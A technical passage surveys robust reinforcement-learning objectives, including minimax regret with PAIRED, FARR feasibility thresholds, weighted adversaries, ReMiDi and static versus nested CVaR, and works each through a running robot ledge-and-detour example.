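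The objective also tends to raise the difficulty gradually, because the maze reward is higher for a quicker solution. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.91 in a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.28 in one it solves in 200. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the adversary gains more from the easier one. Once the protagonist can solve that maze, the regret there falls and the adversary has to find a harder one.

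### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues proved that a minimax regret policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, under three conditions:

- Every success earns more than every failure.
- The returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
- Some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible.

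In the proof, the policy from the third condition always has regret smaller than the gap, because it succeeds whenever the best policy does and the returns within each class are close together. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot be the minimax regret policy.

Training for the best average return has no such guarantee. In one of the team's examples, one policy scores 75 in all five environments, while each of five others scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth. If all environments are equally likely, the other five policies average 80, so training on the average leads to one that scores 0 in one environment. The first policy has a maximum regret of 25, compared with 100 for the others.

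The maze reward does not meet the second condition. Successes earn between 0.1 and nearly 1, a spread of about 0.9, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. The case for PAIRED in mazes therefore depends on the experiments.

In 2020, the team tested trained agents in hand-designed mazes that were new to them, with ten trials for each of five training runs. Agents trained with PAIRED, the regret-based method, solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-minimising adversary. On another maze, called Maze, the rates were 18% and 0%. Agents trained on random mazes never solved Maze either. All three methods did well on the simplest tests, so PAIRED's advantage appeared mainly on long, winding routes.

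### A feasibility threshold

Lanier and colleagues use V* as a test that a condition either passes or fails. In their method, FARR (Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning), a condition is feasible if some policy can reach an expected return of at least λ. The protagonist's payoff in the game is

- J(μ, ν) if V*(ν) ≥ λ,
- C if V*(ν) < λ,

where C is larger than any return the protagonist could earn. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary loses C whenever it chooses an infeasible condition. Any feasible condition is better for it, whatever the protagonist does. An equilibrium of this game is therefore also an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax game restricted to feasible conditions, and the designer does not have to list those conditions in advance.

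The training loop keeps a list of protagonist policies, a list of conditions and a table with the payoff for each pair:

1. Solve the table as a game, which gives each player a probability for every entry on its list.
2. Train a new protagonist policy against the resulting mixture of conditions and add it to the list.
3. Add three randomly chosen conditions. For each, train a separate policy to estimate V*, and enter C in the table if the estimate is below λ.
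4. Run episodes to fill in the remaining payoffs, and repeat.

The first test, Lava World, was a small platform surrounded by lava on a five-by-five grid. The adversary placed a goal that the agent could not see. The agent lost 1 point for each step that did not reach the goal and 15 points for stepping into lava, which also ended the episode. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The adversary could also put the goal in the lava. With λ at −10, those goals were infeasible.

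Minimax training taught the agent to jump straight into the lava, since it would lose 20 points if it searched and didn't find the goal. Training on random goals had the same result because most of the possible goals were in the lava. An adversary rewarded for regret chose mostly reachable goals, but not the mixture that was hardest for the agent. FARR's agent had the best worst-case return over the reachable goals.

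The other tests used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. The adversary chose the two parameters of a probability distribution. At every step, the simulator sampled a horizontal force from that distribution and applied it to the robot's torso. Some distributions made progress almost impossible. The team tried three values of λ for each robot: −1,000, 0 and 1,000 for HalfCheetah, and 200, 400 and 600 for the other two. They also trained seven policies on each of 121 parameter combinations to find out which conditions were feasible.

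Minimax training failed consistently because its adversary always chose forces outside the feasible range. FARR produced robust policies at every threshold. Random and regret training sometimes did well too, including in Hopper at λ = 600, but each was vulnerable to some feasible condition at other thresholds.

The team scored the policies on the same feasible set that FARR trained for, so the results show that FARR achieves its stated objective, but not that a designer can find the right λ. The adversary searched at random instead of learning, which is practical with two parameters but probably not with a hundred.

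### Weighting the protagonist against an oracle

Huang and colleagues combine the protagonist's loss and the best achievable return in a weighted sum. Their adversary maximises

α · [−J(μ, ν)] + (1 − α) · V*(ν).

At α = 1, the adversary is the ordinary minimax adversary. At α = 0.5, its objective is half the regret, so it maximises regret. At α = 0, it ignores the protagonist's return and creates the conditions in which the best policy would earn the most.

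The protagonist maximises its own return, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In this Stackelberg game, the protagonist commits to a policy first, as it does in deployment, where its policy is already fixed when it meets the disturbances. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run episodes against the current adversary with the protagonist and with the oracle agent that estimates V*.
2. Update the protagonist, taking into account how the adversary's reply would change.
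3. Update the adversary on the weighted sum.
4. Train the oracle against the new adversary until it stops improving.

The protagonist's gradient in step 2 is

dJ/dμ = ∂J/∂μ + (dν/dμ)(∂J/∂ν).

Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second term requires a matrix of second derivatives, whose size grows with the square of the number of network weights, so the exact method becomes very slow for large networks.

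The team tested different values of α in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with three engines. During training, the adversary could delay each of the pilot's commands by up to ten steps. During testing, the delay stayed constant throughout each episode.

| α | Result in LunarLander |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not robust to delays |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | Robust |
| 0.6 and 1 | Over-conservative |

All of these runs used the same learning rule, so the differences come from the adversary's objective. The highway-merging comparison could not establish this. The useful range was narrow, however, since a shift from 0.5 to 0.6 made the policy over-conservative. The results also cover only delays of zero to four steps, because every method scored poorly at longer delays.

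Huang and colleagues also adjusted α automatically. At each update, their method finds the weighting that makes the combined gradient of the two terms as short as possible, then moves α part of the way toward it. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained with α fixed at 0.4 or 0.5.

### The objectives on the blocked detour

In the rockfall example, the best achievable return is 8 with no push, 4 with a push on the ledge and 0 when a rockfall also closes the detour. Each choice's regret is the best achievable return in that case minus the choice's own return.

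| Choice | No push | Push on the ledge | Rockfall and push | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 0 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Staying put | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Under minimax regret the robot takes the detour, whereas under ordinary minimax training it stays put. But if the robot takes the detour, the adversary still chooses the rockfall, because the robot then loses 6 points that it would have kept by staying put. If a failed detour lost more than 8 points, its maximum regret would exceed that of staying put, and the robot would not move. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because failures in this example range from −20 to 0 while the gap between success and failure is only 4.

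These choices are for a robot that always does the same thing. If it can choose at random, its lowest maximum regret is 4.8, which it gets by taking the detour 80% of the time and staying put otherwise. A randomising robot would still take the detour some of the time if the loss from a failed detour were more than 8.

With a feasibility threshold λ of 4, the rockfall doesn't count as feasible, because no policy can earn 4 when the detour is closed. The robot therefore takes the detour, however large the penalty for a failed attempt. The same holds for any λ above 0 and no higher than 4. If λ is 0 or below, it is too low, so the rockfall counts as feasible and the robot stays put. If λ is between 4 and 8, it is too high, and a push on the ledge also becomes infeasible because even the detour earns only 4. The adversary may then choose only calm conditions, and the robot recklessly learns to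 take the ledge.

Under the weighted objective, the robot's choice is sensitive to α. When the robot chooses first and the adversary then responds, the robot takes the ledge for α below 1/8, takes the detour between 1/8 and 4/9, and stays put above 4/9. At α = 0.5 it stays put, even though the adversary maximises regret. If the robot takes the detour, this adversary causes a rockfall and the robot gets −6. If the robot stays put, the adversary leaves the route clear, because that maximises regret, and the robot gets 0. Minimax regret would count the missed 8 points against staying put, but a protagonist that maximises its return does not.

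| Objective | Failed detour returns −6 | Failed detour returns −12 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax return | Stays put | Stays put |
| Minimax regret | Detour | Stays put |
| Feasibility, λ = 4 | Detour | Detour |
| Weighted, α = 0.4 | Detour | Stays put |
| Weighted, α = 0.5 | Stays put | Stays put |

A policy can still be too timid even when no task is impossible. In the original ledge example, the robot can always earn at least 4, so a threshold of 4 excludes nothing, and the robot still leaves the ledge once the adversary may push with a probability above 1/7. Minimax regret makes the robot less timid. The detour's maximum regret is 4, on a day without pushes, and the ledge's is 28p − 4, where p is the highest push probability the adversary is allowed. The robot therefore keeps to the ledge until p reaches 2/7, or about 29%.

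### Estimating the best achievable return

Nobody knows V* exactly for a complex task, and estimating it takes training time. FARR trains four policies in each round, three of them only to estimate V*. Each run of the experiments with the three robots took about 72 hours. Huang and colleagues have to retrain their oracle every time the adversary changes.

If the estimator is too weak, solvable conditions look impossible. When PAIRED's antagonist and protagonist both fail in a maze, the estimated regret is zero, even if a better agent could solve it. At an equilibrium of PAIRED's game, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, but this is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. The full minimax regret guarantee requires the antagonist and the adversary to jointly play a best response to the protagonist.

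Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the estimate by comparing the best agent in a population with the population's average. They also tried two agents that swapped roles depending on which was doing better. Both versions still solved some of the hard mazes but did worse than the original. The researchers suggested this was because a changing antagonist cannot coordinate with the adversary.

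Random outcomes bias the estimate the other way. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist both take the ledge, pushes occur in half the episodes, and each runs five episodes. Their average return is −6, but the best of the antagonist's five episodes will probably be an undisturbed crossing worth 8. The estimated regret averages about 13, even though the two policies are identical. The adversary can therefore earn reward by making outcomes more random.

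Many later methods drop the antagonist and keep a stock of environments with high estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two such methods in 2025. One refreshes the stock with randomly generated mazes, and the other also makes small random edits to mazes already in it.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual estimates of regret favour mazes the agent can already solve. One estimate subtracts the agent's predicted return from the best return it has ever achieved in that maze. If the agent has never succeeded there, the best return is 0 and the maze looks worthless. Another estimate averages the cases where the agent did better than it predicted, although in a hard maze it should mostly do worse.

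Their alternative looks for promising moments within an episode. In a deterministic environment with an exact value function V,

regret ≥ max over t of [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ)] − V(s₀).

If the agent happens to reach a state from which it would earn more than it expected at the start, a policy that always went there would do better. The practical version averages similar differences over the episode. A learned value function may be too optimistic about an unsolvable maze, so the method scores any maze the agent has not solved as zero. This also excludes solvable mazes that are still too hard for the agent.

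Mead and colleagues tested the estimate in mazes where the agent sometimes needed a key to open a locked door. The estimate improved both stock-based methods they tried. A learned generator that built the maze as the agent explored it did even better, especially when the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Training with this generator took about four times as long.

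*TRACED* (2025) addresses another source of error by adding a term for the agent's error in predicting the next state. With the right weight, this term gives a tighter bound on the error of the regret estimate. But that weight depends on constants that describe how prediction errors affect the value function, and designers rarely know these constants.

Sampling for learnability uses a simpler score that doesn't require V*. If the agent solves an environment with probability p, the score is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for environments that the agent always or never solves. Measuring p takes many episodes. The method also performed poorly in Mead and colleagues' key mazes. They suggest that the final outcome alone may provide too little information when a task has several stages.

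### Learning which conditions are feasible

In 2026, So and colleagues made finding the feasible set part of the problem. For tasks where the only aim is to avoid failure, they look for the largest set of starting conditions for which one policy can always stay safe. This removes the need for λ, because a run is either safe or not.

Feasibility-Guided Exploration trains a classifier to predict which conditions are feasible. A failed run does not prove that a condition is infeasible, so the training data combine conditions from past safe runs, always labelled feasible, with the results of the current policy. If the two sources contribute equally at a condition that the policy once solved but now always fails, the ideal classifier gives it a score of 0.5, while an infeasible condition gets 0.

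The protagonist then trains on three kinds of conditions. Some come from the original distribution. Others are conditions that the classifier labels infeasible, since the policy may succeed on them and show that the label was wrong. The rest are feasible conditions on which the current policy does badly, included so that it does not lose skills it once had. Because the adversary concentrates on known feasible conditions, it cannot fill all of training with impossible ones.

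In one task, the Hopper robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot could handle flat ground, the method devoted about a third of its samples to the gap, and the policy learned a recovery manoeuvre. Several earlier methods, including PAIRED and FARR, focused on the gap less effectively. Across the main tasks, the new method covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing one.

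Removing the search for unsolved conditions greatly reduced this coverage, and removing the practice on old conditions made training unstable. The method depends on deterministic dynamics. With random disturbances, a robot can survive a dangerous condition by luck, so one safe run doesn't show that the condition can be survived reliably.

### When regret can fall no further

Minimax regret can leave a policy untrained on tasks it could easily learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. The agent earns 1 point for finding the goal and loses 1 for choosing the wrong side. It can only guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret is 1 in both mazes.

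Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the regret is never above 0.9. It will keep choosing the T-mazes, although the agent has nothing left to learn there, so the agent will get almost no practice on the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. A policy that guesses in T-mazes and fails everywhere else still counts as minimax optimal, because its maximum regret is 1.

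They address this by solving a series of games, starting with ordinary minimax regret. After each game, the method fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the adversary chose, removes those environments, and solves the game again for the rest, until none remain. They proved that the final policy keeps the original limit on regret, and that each round lowers the highest regret in the remaining environments or leaves it unchanged.

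In one experiment, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The adversary could hide the answer, in which case the rewards and penalties were ten times as large. Standard regret training mostly trained the agent on hidden answers, and the agent did little better than chance even when the answer was visible. The agent trained with the new algorithm, ReMiDi, also guessed when the answer was hidden but was always right when it was visible.

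A second experiment trained four simulated robots. In some environments, the adversary disturbed the robot's actions while it walked. In others, the robot had to perform a particular action that it could not identify, for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average return over ten training runs for walking with no disturbance.

| Robot | Standard regret training | Return-minimising adversary | ReMiDi |
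|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| HalfCheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Regret training lost as much nominal return here as minimax training did, since both spent most of their time on the guessing task.

The team designed these environments to cause stagnation, and noted that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. It doesn't occur when one policy can do well everywhere, and rough regret estimates often keep the adversary from choosing the environments that would cause it. More accurate estimates could therefore make the problem worse. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in each environment, and this is often impractical outside small problems.

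### Regret as a defence against false observations

Some methods use "regret" for a different quantity. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary that falsifies the protagonist's observations. It defines regret as a policy's return without the adversary minus the same policy's return with it. This difference measures how much the attack lowers the policy's return, but doesn't compare that return with what a better policy could have achieved.

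A policy that achieves nothing can have zero regret in this sense. On the blocked detour, staying put loses nothing to the adversary, while taking the detour loses 10 and taking the ledge loses 28. Minimising this regret alone would therefore make the robot stay put.

Belaire and colleagues recognised that their objective could reduce nominal return, so one version of their method maximises the ordinary value minus β times the regret. In the blocked-detour example, an agent following a similar rule would take the ledge for β below about 0.22, take the detour for β between about 0.22 and 0.4, and stay put for higher β.

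The exact regret is hard to optimise, so they approximate it one step at a time. If z is the observed state and N(z) contains the true states that could lie behind it, the approximate regret is

D(z) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γE[D(z′)],

where a is the policy's action and z′ is the next observation. The method penalises actions whose reward would be much lower if the observation were slightly wrong. A car, for example, learns to leave more room around other vehicles in case its distance sensor is inaccurate. Two of the three versions need no adversary during training.

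The 2024 experiments included PPO, which has no special protection, and WocaR, an earlier method that estimates worst-case return. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the return under an attack designed to change the robot's action as much as possible.

| Robot | PPO | WocaR | Regret-based PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,741 / 970 | 3,136 / 1,510 | 3,473 / 2,783 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,566 / 1,483 | 3,993 / 3,530 | 4,426 / 4,240 |
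| Walker2d | 3,635 / 680 | 4,594 / 3,928 | 4,743 / 3,922 |

In HalfCheetah, the regret-based policy's return was about 20% lower than PPO's without disturbances but almost three times as high under attack. In the other two tasks, its return was higher than PPO's in both conditions. It also outperformed WocaR in all three tasks without disturbances, and under attack it fell behind only in Walker2d, by six points.

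## Conditional value at risk as a scale between average and worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. By setting that fraction, a designer can choose a point between ordinary training and minimax training. Pinto and colleagues used a limit on the adversary's force as a rough proxy for the fraction. If the adversary changes probabilities instead of applying forces, a designer can convert exactly between the limit on those changes and the fraction.

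### Definition

Let R be the return of an episode and q a fraction between 0 and 1. The value at risk (VaR) at level q is the lowest number z for which R ≤ z with probability at least q. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level q is the average return over the worst fraction q of episodes. At q = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as q approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible return.

With a 5% chance of a push, the ledge returns −20 in 5% of episodes and 8 in the rest. The worst 10% of episodes therefore consists of all the falls and an equal number of undisturbed crossings, which average −6. For any q of at least 0.05,

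CVaR of the ledge = [0.05 × (−20) + (q − 0.05) × 8] / q = 8 − 1.4/q.

For a smaller q, the worst fraction contains only falls, so the CVaR is −20.

| Level q | VaR of the ledge | CVaR of the ledge | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.6 | Ledge |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5.2 | Ledge |
| 0.35 | 8 | 4 | Equal |
| 0.2 | 8 | 1 | Detour |
| 0.1 | 8 | −6 | Detour |
| 0.05 | −20 | −20 | Detour |

The detour always returns 4, so it is the better route by CVaR at any q below 0.35. If the robot chose by VaR instead, it would stay on the ledge until q fell to 0.05. The ledge's VaR at the 10% level would still be 8 if the penalty for a fall were 2,000 points, because VaR doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are.

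Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to calculate VaR and optimise CVaR at the same time. For returns, their formula is

CVaR = max over z of { z − (1/q) E[max(z − R, 0)] }.

The best z is the VaR. On the ledge at q = 0.1, z is 8, and the formula gives 8 − 10 × 0.05 × 28 = −6. A common shortcut, averaging all returns no higher than the VaR, works only for continuous distributions. Here it would give 6.6, because no return is higher than 8 and the shortcut would average all of them. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers discrete distributions.

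Conventions vary between papers. Many define CVaR for costs, where high values are bad, and some call the worst 5% "level 0.95".

### The equivalent adversary

CVaR is also the lowest expected return that an adversary can force if it may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/q:

CVaR = min over ξ of E[ξR], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/q and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ is the multiplier for each outcome, and the second condition keeps the total probability at 1. The adversary applies the full multiplier to the worst outcomes until it uses up all the probability, and gives the best outcomes a multiplier of zero. At q = 0.1, it can raise the chance of a push from 5% to 50%, which gives the ledge an expected return of −6. The robot switches routes at q = 0.35 because the adversary can then raise the chance of a push to 5% / 0.35 = 1/7, the same threshold as in minimax training.

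A designer who wants protection against the worst 5% of episodes therefore needs an adversary with a multiplier of 20. The designer can also choose the multiplier first and calculate q from it. For the robot that met five pushes in 100 crossings, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a push was about twice the observed rate. That gives a multiplier of 2, which corresponds to q = 0.5, and the robot takes the ledge.

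The two purposes need separate allowances. Suppose the designer wants a good average over the worst tenth of episodes, and also thinks any outcome may be up to twice as likely as the model predicts. The first concern requires a multiplier of 10 and the second a multiplier of 2, so the combined multiplier is 20 and q has to be 0.05. Using q = 0.1 would cover either concern alone, but not both together.

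As with other limits on the adversary, a low q can make the protagonist give up. If a rockfall closes the detour in 1% of episodes, the detour's CVaR is 4 − 0.1/q for any q of at least 0.01. When q is below 0.025, the adversary can raise the chance of a rockfall above 40%, so the detour's CVaR is negative and the robot stays put.

### A budget for the whole episode

The equivalence so far treats an episode as a single draw from a list of outcomes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended it to an adversary that acts at every step. At step t, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by some δₜ, chosen so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Along every path through the episode, the multipliers must satisfy

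δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η.

For a fixed policy, the lowest expected return under this budget is the CVaR of its total return at level q = 1/η.

This is because the probability of a complete path is the product of its transition probabilities. If the adversary multiplies each of these by some factor, the path's probability is multiplied by the product of the factors. A limit of η on that product is therefore the same as a limit of 1/q on the multiplier for the whole path. The equality holds in general only if the adversary can base its choices on everything that has happened so far, since a path's total return also depends on its full history.

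With a budget of η = 20, the adversary can make one event on a path 20 times as likely, or two events about 4.5 times as likely each. Spread evenly over 20 steps, the budget allows a multiplier of only 1.16 per step. Chow and colleagues compare this budget to the cap that Mannor and colleagues proposed on the number of disturbances, because the logarithms of the multipliers add up to at most log η. Both limits prevent the adversary from choosing the worst transition at every step.

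Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues turned this into a game with a learned adversary in *ACREL* (2021). After each transition, the adversary's remaining budget is divided by the multiplier of the state that occurred. If the adversary made a state less likely and the protagonist reaches it anyway, the remaining budget grows. They proved that if both players are within ε of the game's equilibrium value, the protagonist's CVaR is within ε of the best achievable. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the ideal players.

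### The recursion and where it fails

Chow and colleagues proposed computing the best policy by adding the current risk level y to the state. It starts at q, and the adversary's remaining budget is 1/y. In terms of rewards, their equation is

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over ξ of E₀[ξ(s′) V(s′, y·ξ(s′))] },

where E₀ is the expectation under the nominal model, ξ is at most 1/y, and E₀[ξ] = 1. When the adversary makes the next state more likely, y rises and less budget remains. At y = 1, the budget is used up and the protagonist maximises its ordinary expected return.

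The equation builds on *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals* (Pflug and Pichler, 2015), which splits the CVaR of a given return into CVaRs at later times with changed levels. Chow and colleagues added the maximum over actions. They claimed that the resulting policy is optimal and that a single computation covers every starting level. Many later methods relied on these claims.

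*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) disproved the claim of optimality with a small example. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability, and q is 0.5. In the first state, the agent can take a sure return of 0 or a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. In the second, the return is always 10.

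If the agent gambles, the worst half of episodes consists of the losses, which make up 20% of all episodes, and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is −14. If it takes the sure return, the worst half averages 0. No policy can do better than 0, but the recursion gives 4.

The error comes from swapping the order of the choices. In the true problem, the agent fixes its policy first, and the adversary then finds the worst probabilities for it. In the recursion, the adversary first sets the probability of each starting state, and the agent chooses its action knowing those probabilities. Against the sure return, the adversary does best by making the first state certain. In the recursion, however, that would use up its budget, and the agent would respond by gambling for an average return of 40. The adversary therefore gives the first state a probability of 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of the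 return of 10 and a value of 4. A finer grid of risk levels does not remove this error.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the problem to policies that react to the current risk level. For such a policy, the recursion's value is never below the true CVaR and can be above it. This error is dangerous in a safety application because it makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found an example in which the best action in one state at y = 0.5 depends on whether the episode started at q = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The policy receives the same input in all three cases, so it cannot be optimal for all of them.

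| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A fixed policy's CVaR equals its worst-case return under the episode budget | Holds |
| The recursion gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level | Holds |
| The recursion gives the right CVaR for a policy that reacts to the risk level | False in general; the value can be too high |
| The recursion finds the best policy if the grid of levels is fine enough | False in general |
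| One policy with the risk level as an input is best for every starting level | False in general |
| A recursion that tracks accumulated reward finds the best policy | Holds |

The method in the last row goes back to *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011), where "average value at risk" is another name for CVaR. The method starts from the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. For a fixed threshold z, maximising CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall below z, which is an ordinary decision problem if the state includes the threshold. After a reward r, the new threshold is (z − r)/γ. The designer solves this problem for many starting thresholds and keeps the policy with the highest CVaR.

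If the ledge has a 5% chance of a push, the robot takes the detour when its threshold is below about 5.3 and the ledge when it is higher. With a threshold of 8, even the detour's certain return of 4 counts as a shortfall, so the robot accepts some risk to avoid that shortfall. The method's drawback is computational, because the threshold can be any number, whereas the risk level always lies between 0 and 1. This is one reason researchers preferred the other recursion.

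A hard limit on KL divergence also corresponds to a risk measure, the entropic value at risk (EVaR). At level q, the adversary can choose any model with a divergence of at most ln(1/q). EVaR is much more conservative than CVaR at the same level. Under EVaR the robot leaves the ledge once q is below about 0.94, compared with 0.35 under CVaR. Hau and colleagues showed that a published recursion for EVaR can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy.

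### When a plan changes on the way

Optimizing the CVaR of the total return, called static CVaR, can produce a plan that the protagonist would reject halfway through. Suppose the robot normally takes a road that gives a return of 10. In one episode out of ten, the road is closed and the robot must choose between the ledge and the detour.

At the start, with q = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those in which the road is closed. CVaR is the average return over those episodes, which is 6.6 if the robot takes the ledge and 4 if it takes the detour, so the best plan is to take the ledge. But if the robot finds the road closed and calculates CVaR again with q = 0.1, the ledge has a CVaR of −6, so the robot takes the detour.

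This is time inconsistency, meaning that the ranking of two choices changes although nothing unexpected has happened. The example follows one in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), which distinguishes three ways to handle the problem. The agent can keep recalculating with the same CVaR level and abandon its earlier plans. It can commit to the plan that was best at the start, which means changing the level along the way. Or it can apply CVaR separately at each step.

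In the road example, committing to the plan means raising the level from 0.1 to 1 when the road is closed. The adversary has used its entire budget of 10 to make the closure certain, so it cannot also make a push more likely. Pflug and Pichler showed that, without such adjustments, only the average and the worst case are time consistent. Because the right adjustments can be hard to find, *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), which compares static and step-by-step CVaR for financial hedging, treats the static strategy as a commitment made at the start.

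Committing to the ledge is correct if the designer wants a good average over the robot's worst days. If the designer wants to protect each crossing, they should apply q = 0.1 to crossings, and the robot should take the detour.

### CVaR applied at each step

Nested CVaR avoids time inconsistency by applying the same level to the next state's value at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ CVaR[V(s′)] }.

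A state's value no longer depends on how the protagonist got there, so ordinary dynamic programming works. But the adversary gets a new budget of 1/q at each step. Chow and colleagues cite Osogami's proof that such step-by-step risk measures are equivalent to robust Markov decision processes with rectangular uncertainty sets. Nested CVaR can therefore compound pessimism in the same way.

Suppose the ledge has two halves, each with an independent 10% chance of a gust, and the robot falls only if gusts hit it on both. The chance of a fall is 1%. Under static CVaR with q = 0.1, the adversary can raise that chance to 10%, so the ledge is worth 8 − 28 × 0.1 = 5.2 and the robot takes it.

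For nested CVaR, the calculation starts with the second half:

1. If a gust hit the robot on the first half, it now has a 10% chance of falling. The worst tenth of outcomes contains only falls, so this state is worth −20.
2. If no gust hit it on the first half, it cannot fall, and the state is worth 8.
3. At the start, there is a 10% chance of the state worth −20. It makes up the whole worst tenth, so the ledge is worth −20.

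The robot takes the detour to avoid a 1% risk because the adversary multiplied that probability by 10 twice, raising it to 100%. The result also can't be interpreted simply as an average over a stated fraction of episodes. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes nested risk measures as typically hard to interpret, while static ones appeal mainly because they are easy to interpret.

Gagne and Dayan constructed a more extreme case at the same level. Their nested agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a path where the probability of losing 5 is only 0.001, even after an unlucky first move.

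Gagne and Dayan also calculated policies for an agent on a grid above a lava pit. The agent gained 3 points for reaching the goal on the right, lost 2 for quitting on the left, and lost 15 for falling into the lava. Any move could make it slip downwards, and moving right doubled the risk. At q = 0.18, the agent that committed to its plan headed for the goal from every square. The agent that kept recalculating set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped. The nested agent quit at the start. The committed policy may not be optimal, because they computed it with the recursion of Chow and colleagues, which can miss the best policy. This does not affect the nested agent's decision to quit.

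Nested CVaR can be less pessimistic than static CVaR. In the 20-step walk with a 0.02 chance of a fall at each step, suppose the return is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. At q = 0.5, nested CVaR doubles the chance of a fall at each step, so the robot finishes with probability 0.96²⁰, or 44%. Static CVaR doubles the chance of falling during the whole walk, from 33% to 66%, so the robot finishes only 34% of the time. The static adversary's remaining budget grows after each safe step, because that step was less likely under the adversary than under the nominal model. With nested CVaR, the budget is the same at every step. The nested form is therefore most pessimistic when harm requires several unlucky events, and can be milder when one accident is enough.

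Even nested CVaR does not make every optimal policy time consistent. CVaR is unaffected by differences between outcomes outside the worst fraction, so a policy can make poor choices after a lucky start and still achieve the best value. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that giving the ordinary average some weight in the risk measure removes this problem.

### Disturbances missing from the nominal model

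Like a limit on KL divergence, both forms of CVaR exclude any event that has zero probability under the nominal model. If a push has nominal probability p, the ledge's CVaR at level q is 8 − 28p/q until q is small enough for the adversary to make a push certain. With p = 0, the CVaR is therefore 8 at every level.

A rare disturbance causes nearly the same problem. If the probability of a push is 0.1% in the simulator but 20% in reality, the robot leaves the ledge only when q is below 0.007. At q = 0.05, which sounds cautious, the adversary can raise the probability of a push to only 2%.

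In a simulator with no randomness, a deterministic policy that always starts from the same state gets the same return in every episode. Its worst 5% of episodes are no different from the rest, so CVaR training is the same as ordinary training. Godbout and colleagues assume random transitions because their adversary can change the probabilities of next states that were already reachable but cannot add new ones. An adversary that applies forces, like the one that pushes Hopper's foot, can create new outcomes even in a deterministic simulator.

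A designer can add the missing disturbances to the nominal model, for example by drawing the floor's friction at random for each episode or including occasional pushes. CVaR then covers them, but the designer has to choose their probabilities, which affect the amount of protection as much as q does. At q = 0.1, the robot takes the ledge if the designer sets the chance of a push at 1%, and takes the detour if the chance is 2%.

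## Training with risk-averse objectives

Choosing q and a nominal model defines the policy a designer wants, but a learning algorithm still has to find it. Training on the worst outcomes can produce an over-conservative policy even when the risk level is reasonable.

The methods also differ in whether they protect against chance, model error or estimation error, although papers often call all three "risk". In the ledge example, chance means that pushes come in 5% of crossings and nobody can predict which. Model error means that the simulator assumes 5% when the real rate is 20%. Estimation error means that the robot has crossed too few times to estimate the value of crossing accurately, which more training would correct.

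### The CVaR policy gradient

The most direct method estimates the gradient of CVaR from a batch of episodes, using an update that Tamar and colleagues derived in 2015. For N episodes with returns Rᵢ, the update is

(1/qN) Σ (Rᵢ − v) Σₜ ∇ log μ(aₜ | sₜ),

where v is the value at risk in the batch, and the first sum covers only episodes with Rᵢ ≤ v. At q = 0.05, 95 of every 100 episodes contribute nothing, so the algorithm needs about 20 times as many episodes as ordinary training to fill an update of the same size. The factor Rᵢ − v is also never positive. The update can make the actions in bad episodes less likely, but it never directly reinforces the actions in good ones.

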